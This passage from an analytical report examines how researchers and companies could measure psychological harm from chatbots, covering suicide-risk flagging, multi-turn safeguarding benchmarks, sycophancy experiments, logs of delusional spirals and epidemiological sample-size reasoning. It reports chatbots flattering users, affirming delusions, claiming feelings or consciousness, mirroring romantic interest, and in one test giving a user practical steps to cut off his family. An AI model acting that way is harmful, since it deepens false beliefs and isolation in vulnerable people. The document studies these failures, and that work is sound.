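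### Acting on a flag

With 800 million weekly users, the illustrative system above would correctly flag about 504,000 people a week and wrongly flag about 800,000. Most false flags do little damage if they only make the chatbot mention a helpline, but they could do a lot if they lead the company to contact a parent or the police.

Psychiatry has long faced this problem. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm, mostly from health records. The algorithms identified between 45 and 82 percent of the people who later came to harm, depending on the outcome and study design. They also calculated how often a flag would be right if it raised the estimated odds of the outcome tenfold. In the general population, where about one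 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, only 0.1 percent of flags for suicide would be right. Among people who had recently left hospital after self-harm, 66 percent of flags for further self-harm would be right.

Predicting a death months ahead is harder than recognising distress in a conversation, so chatbot companies may do better than this. But the reviewers' advice may still apply. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient treated for self-harm, rather than use an algorithm to decide who gets help.

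An intervention can also change what the company sees afterwards. In a viewpoint article, Morrin and colleagues question ending a conversation abruptly once suicide comes up. In psychotherapy, an imposed ending is associated with poorer outcomes, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. If a distressed user responds by moving to another service, the company will record less distress even though the person is no better.

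### Risk spread over many messages

People often reveal distress gradually, in passing remarks that seem unimportant on their own. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how chatbots handle this. They worked with three mental health support workers in London to write an everyday conversation in which a user sends 21 messages, asking for help with things like cooking and replying to a friend. In each of nine scenarios, the user also makes five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, these concern withdrawal from others, poor concentration, appetite, motivation and sleep.

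In one version of the conversation, the user made all five remarks in the last message, and in the other, the user spread them evenly throughout. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. They almost always expected the same response in both versions. The table gives the share of final replies that met their standard.

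| Model | Remarks together | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71 percent of the conversations with spread-out remarks, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the system instructions, safety classifiers and memory that companies add to their products, so ChatGPT might do better. A Claude model graded the replies and could have been biased towards the other Claude models. But one of the researchers graded 80 replies without knowing which version they came from, and those grades closely matched the model's, so bias probably doesn't explain such large gaps.

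The experiment tested chatbots' replies, not monitoring systems, but software that rates messages one at a time would have the same trouble with five mild remarks. Software that rates whole conversations would miss remarks spread over several of them. If a user mentions poor sleep on Monday, an argument on Wednesday and a missed shift on Friday, each conversation might count as mild or not at all. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, for privacy reasons, and acknowledge that some effects become visible only across conversations.

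A single score for a conversation can also hide changes within it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found four patterns in simulated mental health conversations: the chatbot's behaviour stayed safe, worsened early, worsened gradually, or worsened and then recovered. A company that rated only the last reply could mistake a conversation that recovered for one that was safe throughout.

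### People and effects that leave no trace

Many people never mention their distress. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors, in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. They also cite research on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. If trained staff can miss people at high risk in person, software that has only text to work from will surely miss some too. Morrin and colleagues add that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind.

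Other effects happen outside the conversation. A company can see that someone was chatting at three in the morning, but not whether they would otherwise have been asleep. It also can't see that a friend has stopped calling or that a manager has noticed worse work. Researchers can ask about such changes in surveys and trials.

Users also disappear from the data when they leave, and the data doesn't show whether they lost interest, quit because the chatbot made them miserable, or died. Earlier conversations may be gone by the time anyone looks for them. When someone with a personal ChatGPT account deletes a conversation, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, apart from legal and security exceptions, but a relative might not raise the alarm until months later.

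Some services have no central record to search. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that eligible business customers can build products on its models without OpenAI keeping any prompts or replies. Automated checks still run, but they currently examine each interaction separately. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, no company has a log. Rates from ChatGPT and Claude may not apply to these users, who could be at higher or lower risk.

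### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has tried to connect warning signs across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation if it is relevant to a serious safety concern, for example to recognise that an ordinary-looking request is dangerous. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. Mental health experts advised on when the system should write a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

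In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. In long single conversations, the company's wider training updates improved safe responses by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent safe responses or from 60 to 90 percent.

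The company also evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes presumably contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats a user later. The scores also don't measure how often the system failed to write a note when it should have.

ChatGPT's safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may extend them to biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention dependence, delusions or withdrawal from other people. The summaries may therefore help ChatGPT respond to some of the most severe cases without helping anyone estimate how many milder ones there are.

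### Following people over time

More broadly, Morrin and colleagues propose in *JMIR Mental Health* that researchers assess how a whole dialogue develops. This would include how many messages pass before the first sign of high risk, whether the chatbot challenges a false belief, and whether the user becomes more certain of it. Researchers would also need to check short tests against much longer conversations, since harmful ones often run to hundreds of exchanges.

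They also want to track how users fare after a conversation. Researchers could first ask users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue. Later, researchers could ask about sleep that night and behaviour afterwards. For serious cases, clinicians would report episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

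Such links could show, for example, whether people whose chatbots repeatedly confirmed a delusion went to hospital more often than people whose chatbots challenged it. Researchers would still have to account for how ill each person was beforehand.

The existing collections of conversations are too small and selective to measure what automated monitoring misses. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, and excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) used the long-term histories of 22 people to build realistic simulations of mental health crises. Simulations avoid putting anyone at risk, but they can't show what would have happened to a real user.

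Morrin and colleagues hope that donated transcripts will move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". A scheme that starts with suspected cases can't show how common harm is by itself, because that requires also counting people who came to no harm. Random recruitment would help, but at OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, 10,000 random donors would include only about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Random samples would therefore work better for common, milder harms. To study psychosis, researchers would also need to recruit patients and compare them with similar people who stayed well.

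### The privacy objection

Detecting harm that builds up over months requires storing and linking some of the most private things people write. Most of the people flagged for a rare problem may not have it, as the false-flag example shows. Monitoring could also lead users in distress to say less if they come to believe that staff read their conversations, and the company would then detect fewer of them. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who thought a person was involved.

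Companies can reduce the intrusion by limiting what people see. Sharma and colleagues had software summarise groups of conversations so they could describe patterns without quoting individual users. Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results, deleting them when they are no longer needed and never using them to judge individual users. Morrin and colleagues would require consent for donated transcripts, remove identifying details and allow access only through secure research systems.

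Software could also follow a user over time without showing staff the conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system that does this, called Private Safety Processing, with business customers. The conversations stay on the customer's systems or under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a risk. Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Thirty days is too short to follow harm that develops over months.

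OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to detect misuse, not psychological harm, and it doesn't cover personal ChatGPT accounts, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out. A similar system could in principle count how many users show worsening signs of psychological harm over several months and report only the totals.

Stronger privacy makes those totals harder to check. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on synthetic or public conversations so that staff needn't routinely read real ones, but they warn that a detector's estimated probabilities may not hold in real use. For a rare problem, a small unnoticed change in the false-positive rate could double the apparent number of cases. A company could ask a random sample of users to let clinicians check their conversations, but people with something painful to hide would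 probably refuse more often.

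## Do mild and severe chatbot harms have the same causes?

Mild cases outnumber severe ones in the Claude logs, but that doesn't mean they have the same causes. Minor injuries also outnumbered serious ones at the companies Martin and Black studied, and many of the minor injuries had different causes from the serious ones. Making chatbots less sycophantic in everyday conversations might also prevent psychosis and suicide, depending on how severe harm develops.

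### One pathway or several

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a single escalating pathway. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The pathway begins when a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. The user becomes more certain and writes with more conviction, which pushes the chatbot's replies further in the same direction. The user also comes to rely on the chatbot and sees less of the people who might disagree. At the extreme, the user holds a fixed false belief and becomes ill. On this model, someone with a mild harm is at an early stage of the process that leads to a severe one.

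Dohnány and colleagues simulated part of this process by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot. In 300 simulations, the two discussed a worrying event at work over ten turns. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six styles, from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but the simulation could not test the effects of a user losing friends or sleep.

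Alternatively, severe harm may have several causes of its own. A man with schizophrenia may already be relapsing when he tells a chatbot about his delusion. A woman in a suicidal crisis may get one bad answer from a chatbot she has hardly used. Neither has to become reliant on the chatbot or isolated first. Researchers quoted in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* found that every version of ChatGPT they tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses to psychotic prompts at a rate they considered unacceptable in health care.

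The two models lead to different predictions about what happens if a developer reduces everyday sycophancy. Suppose, using invented figures, that of a million users, one in ten comes to rely on a chatbot, one in ten of those withdraws from other people, and one in ten of those develops a fixed false belief. The developer then makes the chatbot less sycophantic, so a fifth fewer people come to rely on it.

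| Illustrative case | Users who rely on the chatbot | Users with a fixed false belief |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| One pathway, sycophancy matters at every step | 80,000 | 512 |
| One pathway, sycophancy matters only at the first step | 80,000 | 800 |
| Separate pathways, sycophancy matters only for reliance | 80,000 | 1,000 |

If sycophancy makes each of the three steps more likely, and reducing it makes each step a fifth less likely, severe harm falls by about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) while mild harm falls by a fifth. If mild and severe harm have separate causes, severe harm may not fall at all.

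Mild and severe harms could also share a cause without one leading to the other. For example, sycophancy could make healthy users overconfident and strengthen the delusions of people who are already ill, even if nobody moves from the first group to the second. In that case, reducing sycophancy would help both groups, but limiting how long people can chat might help only one.

### What sycophancy does to ordinary users

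The best evidence that sycophancy affects people without a mental illness is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The team first compared 11 language models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than the people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

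Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
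|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43 to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21 to 28% lower | 10% lower |

For the real conflicts, these effects were 1.04 and 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also trusted it more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects persisted when the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and when they told participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person.

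These results support the first links of the escalating pathway, from agreement to certainty and from agreement to a wish to come back, but they don't test the later ones. Each participant had one conversation or read one reply, and nobody measured whether they returned, saw less of their friends or came to believe anything delusional. Feeling too sure of oneself in a quarrel is also much less serious than psychosis. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than flattery making them more sure.

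### Attachment, reliance and distorted beliefs

Anthropic's data cover some of the later links. Sharma and colleagues examined Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They found evidence of actual distortion more often when users were more vulnerable, relied on Claude more, were more attached to it, or treated it more as an authority. The associations were strongest for attachment and for treating Claude as an authority. This pattern is consistent with reliance and attachment leading to false beliefs.

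Signs of attachment and distortion could also appear in the same conversations because attached users tell Claude more, even if neither causes the other. Someone who treats a chatbot as a close friend will probably report back on what they did with its advice, whereas someone who asks one question and leaves won't. The same model also rated both attachment and distortion, so an alarming conversation may have received high ratings on every scale.

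Only some harms seem to escalate during a conversation. Potential distortion of beliefs mostly intensified as users built on each confirmation, while potential distortion of value judgments and actions mostly stayed level as users came back for another verdict on a partner or another message to send. Sharma and colleagues based this on summaries of groups of similar conversations, so it describes broad patterns rather than individual users. But if this pattern holds, when a person lets Claude write all their messages to a boyfriend, the potential harm usually doesn't get worse within that conversation.

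The most detailed record of severe cases is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot messages, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had a language model apply them to every message. The model's labels agreed moderately well with those of the majority of human raters, with a kappa of 0.57.

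More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though the researchers' definition was broad enough to include summarising what the user had just written. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages, and claimed or implied feelings or consciousness in 21.2 percent. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their own messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient.

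These exchanges were also associated with longer conversations. Half of all conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been very long. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. The researchers accept that romance may keep people talking, or that people who are already absorbed may turn to romance.

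In the logs, agreement, attachment and delusion grow together in the same conversations, which fits the escalating pathway. But all 19 people had shown signs of delusions, and the study had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots flatter those users too, and if 70 percent of the messages those users receive are also sycophantic, sycophancy alone can't explain why some people become deluded and others don't.

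### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A better test would change how sycophantic a chatbot is and leave everything else the same. OpenAI accidentally came close to running one in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days after widespread criticism. The update reached everyone who used GPT-4o, not only people who may have sought out an agreeable chatbot because they were unwell. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the suspected cause changed for reasons unrelated to who was at risk.

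Reported cases cluster after the update, and most of the dated onsets in the Human Line Project accounts fall between April and September 2025. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) also note in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that people seldom reported delusions linked to GPT-4o until about a year after its May 2024 release, by which time successive updates had made it more sycophantic. They call the timing suggestive but can't tell whether cases increased or only attention did.

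The update reached all of ChatGPT's users at about the same time, so there was no group without it for comparison. The cluster could also come from growing use, publicity or the timing of the Human Line Project's form. Another possible cause is the memory feature that ChatGPT gained in the same month, because it can let the chatbot continue a delusion from an earlier conversation.

The timing also fits the withdrawn update less well than it first seems. If a few days of extra flattery had caused most of the cases, many would have begun then or soon after, and the number of new cases would then have fallen. Instead, the cases began over a span of six months, which suggests a lasting cause, such as the memory feature, the growth in use or the versions of GPT-4o that stayed available.

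Researchers could remove some of these problems by comparing ChatGPT with another chatbot over the same months:

estimated effect = change in rate among ChatGPT users − change in rate among the other chatbot's users

Suppose, with invented figures, that new psychotic episodes rose from 10 to 14 per 100,000 ChatGPT users and from 10 to 12 per 100,000 users of the other chatbot. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimate of two extra episodes per 100,000 ChatGPT users. Using rates accounts for growth in the number of users, and the subtraction removes the effect of publicity if it influenced both groups equally. This method can't separate the effect of flattery from that of memory, because ChatGPT gained both at once. To separate them, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users who had memory switched on with similar users who didn't. The Human Line accounts can't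 support either comparison, because nobody knows how many users they came from.

### What an earlier illness implies

Many of the people affected had been ill before. The Vanderbilt raters thought chatbots had mostly made existing symptoms worse, and the Danish study covered only patients of psychiatric services. This seems to favour a separate pathway, in which illness causes both the delusion and the intense chatbot use.

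Nicholls and colleagues, though, describe published cases in people with no psychiatric history as well as cases that involved earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation or lack of sleep. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites the Vanderbilt team's finding that a disproportionate number of cases are first episodes of psychosis. Milder symptoms often precede a first episode, so the person may not have been well beforehand.

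An earlier diagnosis is also compatible with a single pathway, because illness may make people move along it faster. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so each confirmation from a chatbot may strengthen a belief more. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also lonelier on average, and lonely people tend to use chatbots more. Relapse rates could show whether agreement makes things worse for people who are already ill. If patients relapse more often when their chatbot confirms a delusion than when it questions it, sycophancy is contributing, whatever their diagnosis. Equal rates would mean that the chatbot's agreement isn't affecting the course of the illness.

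Simulations that vary the user's illness partly answer this question. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user in their 810 conversations one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking agreement or emotional support. A language model rated the chatbots' replies as most concerning for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The ratings of concern also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for psychosis and mania.

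When Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated healthy users with the same six aims, the chatbots' replies were significantly less concerning. This suggests that the danger comes from the combination of the user's condition and the chatbot's behaviour, so counting supportive replies to all users would be a poor way to estimate severe harm. But some of the difference probably comes from how the replies were scored, because agreeing with a healthy person is less likely to reinforce a harmful belief.

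One result from the same simulations supports escalation. The University of Oxford, whose researchers helped lead the study, reports that replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made later exchanges safer. According to the lead author's slides, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, reducing one type of risk can make another worse, which suggests that the risks don't all have the same cause.

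### Flattering replies and dangerous replies

Tests on chatbots can also show whether mild and severe failures go together. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, asked for the next reply and rated it for 16 behaviours. The table shows three of the models they tested.

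| Model | Sycophantic replies | Replies with delusional content | Replies that discouraged self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 12.8% | 5.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 were about equally sycophantic, but GPT-5.4 produced delusional content half as often and discouraged harm nearly five times as often. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model tested, so a developer who measured only sycophancy would have ranked it safest, but it rarely discouraged harm. The comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen, since a model that simply refuses to discuss suicide may not be counted as discouraging it. Still, the results suggest that training a chatbot to flatter less won't necessarily teach it to respond well in a crisis.

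Long conversations also affected these behaviours differently. With 100 more earlier messages in the chatbot's context, delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points and discouragement of harm fell by about 4, while sycophancy showed no clear change. With 350 more, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A company that monitored only sycophancy would have missed both the rise in delusional content and the fall in discouragement of harm.

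Nicholls and colleagues found that a long conversation history can have opposite effects on different models. A researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, had a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 in which Lee came to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models the same difficult messages from Lee with none, part or all of this conversation as history. People rated the replies from 0 to 3 for several kinds of risky and protective behaviour. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective as the history grew.

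Their results suggest that praise matters less than agreement. They rated praise of the user separately from acceptance of the delusion, and the two didn't consistently go together. They tested the original 2024 version of GPT-4o, which praised Lee only mildly (1.00) but readily accepted his delusions (2.13). OpenAI could therefore have removed the compliments that people complained about in April 2025 without fixing the more dangerous problem of accepting delusions.

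A single failed response can also cause harm without a gradual slide beforehand, as Grok 4.1 Fast illustrates. It scored 1.65 for risk with no conversation history, and when Lee proposed cutting off his family, it gave him practical steps for doing so. A person in crisis could receive such a reply to their first message.

All these tests measure what chatbots write rather than how it affects people, and each draws on limited data. Nicholls and colleagues used one fictional user and mostly collected a single reply for each combination of model, message and history. The test by Moore and colleagues may understate the danger of real products. When they replayed the old conversations to GPT-4o, 50.3 percent of its replies contained delusional content, compared with 86.2 percent in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some drop was expected because the researchers had picked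 those conversations for their harmful behaviour, but the lack of memory and other ChatGPT features in the test may also have contributed.

The evidence that mild and severe harms share a cause is strongest for delusions, where a chatbot's agreement can plausibly harm both healthy and ill people. It is weaker for suicide, where failing to recognise a crisis can be dangerous even without flattery. Andrew Hale proposed a separate triangle for each type of workplace event, and this approach therefore seems a better starting point for chatbots than one triangle for all psychological harm.

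### Which mild events are precursors

Martin and Black classify workplace accidents by whether a repeat could realistically kill someone or change their life. The same test can separate mild chatbot events that are precursors to severe harm from those that are merely common. The answers below are judgments from the evidence so far, since nobody has followed enough users to measure how often each event leads to something worse.

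| Mild event | Severe harm it could become | Precursor? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot keeps confirming an unlikely belief and the user grows more certain | Delusion | Yes |
| A user hides such a belief from family or doctors | Delusion that goes untreated | Yes |
| A user chats through several nights, sleeps little and feels full of energy | Mania | Yes, especially after earlier episodes |
| A chatbot mishandles a mention of suicide but the user comes to no harm | Suicide | Yes |
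| A user becomes attached to a companion chatbot | Withdrawal, or a crisis if the companion disappears | Only if it displaces other people |
| A user regrets sending a message that a chatbot wrote | Broken relationship | Probably not for illness |
| A user relies on a chatbot for routine writing | Loss of a skill | Probably not for illness |

The strongest candidate for a mild harm that shares causes with a severe one is a growing conviction that stops short of a delusion. Nicholls and colleagues describe users who become preoccupied with ideas they developed with a chatbot. They also describe online communities, perhaps with thousands of members, that treat chatbots' writing about consciousness as revelation. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes the term "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" for a spectrum that runs from these milder effects to psychosis. The term is useful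 for collecting cases, but it doesn't establish that people move from one end to the other, and most people with a strange new idea presumably lose interest in it.

A chatbot's mishandling of a user's mention of suicide is a precursor in a different sense, like the rock falls in American mines that hurt nobody. It doesn't depend on the user getting worse over weeks, so even a single case matters. Companies can learn from these cases without waiting for a death, as long as they review the chatbot's reply as well as the user's distress.

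Relying on a chatbot for emails or reports has no comparable route to psychosis or suicide. One of the 19 people in the donated logs did begin by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. But so many people write with chatbots that counting them would be almost no help in identifying who is at risk. The warning sign was that the user began to treat the character as real. Relying on chatbots for writing may still cause other harm, for instance to a student who never learns to structure an argument. A company could have good reasons to reduce that reliance, but it shouldn't expect fewer psychotic episodes as a result.

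### Evidence that would decide between the models

The most direct test would be to make a chatbot less sycophantic for a randomly chosen group of users before the rest. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than they already had, and the company could compare mild and severe harm in the two groups. If both kinds of harm were lower in the first group, sycophancy would be a shared cause, but if only mild harm were lower, reducing sycophancy would not prevent severe harm.

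Severe outcomes are so rare that the trial would have to be very large. For a standard test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of users needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of users in each group who suffer the outcome. If less sycophancy reduced severe harm from 5 to 4 per 10,000 users (both figures are invented), the researchers would need about 700,000 people in each group. OpenAI has enough users for this, but the researchers would also need hospital records, with users' consent.

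A second randomized change could show whether reliance is a step towards delusions. For example, the company could give half of each group reminders to take breaks and see people they know. If the reminders reduced reliance and isolation but not delusions, it would look doubtful that one leads to the other, even if making the chatbot less sycophantic had reduced all three.

Smaller studies could compare donated transcripts from people who became deluded with those of equally heavy users who stayed well, to check whether agreement, reliance and isolation came before the delusions, and in that order. They would also need to include people whose harm began suddenly, because a study of long conversations would miss them. The delusional-spirals study calls for companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases as well as confirmed harm, which would help to show how often a precursor is not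 followed by harm.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the chatbot adapted its replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages. A trial could test whether the same change makes patients less certain of their delusions a week later, and whether fewer of them relapse.

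## How population studies could reveal small emotional effects

If a chatbot made each of its users very slightly sadder, case reports, incident databases and conversation logs would not show the effect, because nobody would have anything to report and no conversation would look alarming. Yet among a hundred million users, the effect could push hundreds of thousands of people over a threshold for depression. Researchers could detect it only by comparing large groups of people.

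### Rose's population shift

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose set out the reasoning in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). According to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, he separated the question of why one person falls ill while others stay well from the question of why one population has more illness than another. Genes might explain why one man in a town has high blood pressure and his neighbour doesn't. But if the whole town eats salty food, a study within the town won't reveal the effect of salt, because nobody there eats a low-salt diet to compare with.

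According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose also argued that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In an invented example, a million people with a risk of one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 cases, while 10,000 people with a risk of one in 50 would produce 200.

Rose and Simon Day tested a related idea in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), using data on adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. They compared each population's average with the share of its people at the extreme. The correlation, which would be 1 if the average predicted that share perfectly, was 0.97 for alcohol, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for salt. They concluded that such distributions "move up and down as a whole". *Public mental health from an international perspective* reports that, in the same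 data, a drop of only 15 ml a week in average alcohol intake was associated with a considerable drop in problem drinking.

Part of this correlation is built in, because heavy drinkers raise their population's average. A country where a minority drank enormous amounts could have a high average and many heavy drinkers even if everyone else drank nothing. Differences between countries also don't prove that a change in one country's average will change its number of extreme cases.

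The pattern extends to mental health. Goodman and Goodman (2010), in *Population mean scores predict child mental disorder rates*, note that a population's average score predicts its share of high scorers among adults, and they found the same for children in Britain. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* cites an estimate that up to three quarters of the social disability related to depression may occur in people whose symptoms are too mild to count as a case.

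To see what a small population shift would do, suppose that a symptom score follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, then:

share above the cutoff = 1 − Φ(cutoff − shift)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point, and the cutoff and shift are in SDs. The table shows the effect of an illustrative shift of 0.1 SD.

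| Cutoff above the original average | Share above it before | Share above it after | Additional people per 100 million | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 15.87% | 18.41% | 2.5 million | 16% |
| 2 SD | 2.28% | 2.87% | 600,000 | 26% |
| 3 SD | 0.13% | 0.19% | 50,000 | 38% |

Most of the additional cases are mild, but severe cases increase by the largest proportion. If chatbots worked like this, the common-cause hypothesis would be true, because one small effect would produce the additional cases at every level. But suicide and psychosis may not simply be the far end of a symptom scale, so the table can't be used to predict them.

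None of the 600,000 people would stand out. The PHQ-9 is a common depression questionnaire with scores from 0 to 27. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reported an SD of 6.7 in a survey of US adults. A shift of 0.1 SD is therefore about two thirds of a point, which is less than the smallest change the questionnaire can record for one person. A doctor who saw one of these people would find someone who had already been close to the threshold and was now just above it.

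### When only some people shift

The figure of 600,000 depends on everyone shifting equally. The average can also rise by 0.1 SD if a few people get much worse, or if only people with few symptoms get slightly worse. In each of the illustrative cases below, the average rises by 0.1 SD and the cutoff stays at 2 SD.

| Who shifts | Share above the cutoff | Additional people per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
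| Everyone, by 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 600,000 |
| A random tenth of people, by 1 SD | 3.63% | 1.4 million |
| The half with below-average symptoms, by 0.2 SD | 2.28% | None |

We therefore can't tell from an average alone how many people become ill. If a random tenth of people shifted by 0.1 SD, there would be about 60,000 additional cases, but the average would rise by only 0.01 SD, which most studies would not detect.

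This problem has come up with obesity, where Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, questioned whether shifting a whole population was the best approach to prevention. An equal shift across all users seems unlikely for chatbots, because emotional use in the ChatGPT logs was concentrated among a small share of users. Researchers can partly check for an unequal shift by comparing the spread of scores as well as the averages. If a random tenth of people shifted by 1 SD, the SD of the whole group would rise by about 4 percent, whereas an equal shift would leave it unchanged.

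### Why mild and severe harm need different studies

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of *d* SDs, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × 7.84 ÷ *d*²

That is about 1,570 people for a shift of 0.1 SD. Studying rare events requires far larger groups because most participants never experience them and so provide little information. The next table compares three effects, all with invented rates.

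| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Average symptoms rise by 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| Share of people who become clinically depressed rises from 7 to 8% | 11,000 |
| An event that strikes 1 in 10,000 becomes twice as common | 235,000 |

A trial with 1,570 people in each group would probably include no cases of the rare event, even if the chatbot doubled the risk. Researchers could recruit that many people for a few weeks, but recruiting 470,000 and following them for a year would be extremely expensive. Trials therefore suit mild, common effects. Health registers are more suitable for studying hospital admissions and deaths because they already cover millions of people.

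Trials need fewer participants if researchers measure everyone at the start as well as the end. People who are lonely in January are usually still lonely in February, so researchers can use the first measurement to account for much of the difference between individuals. If the correlation between the two measurements is *r*, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². If the correlation were 0.8, for example, a trial would need about 565 people in each group instead of 1,570.

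### Trials that compare kinds of chatbot use

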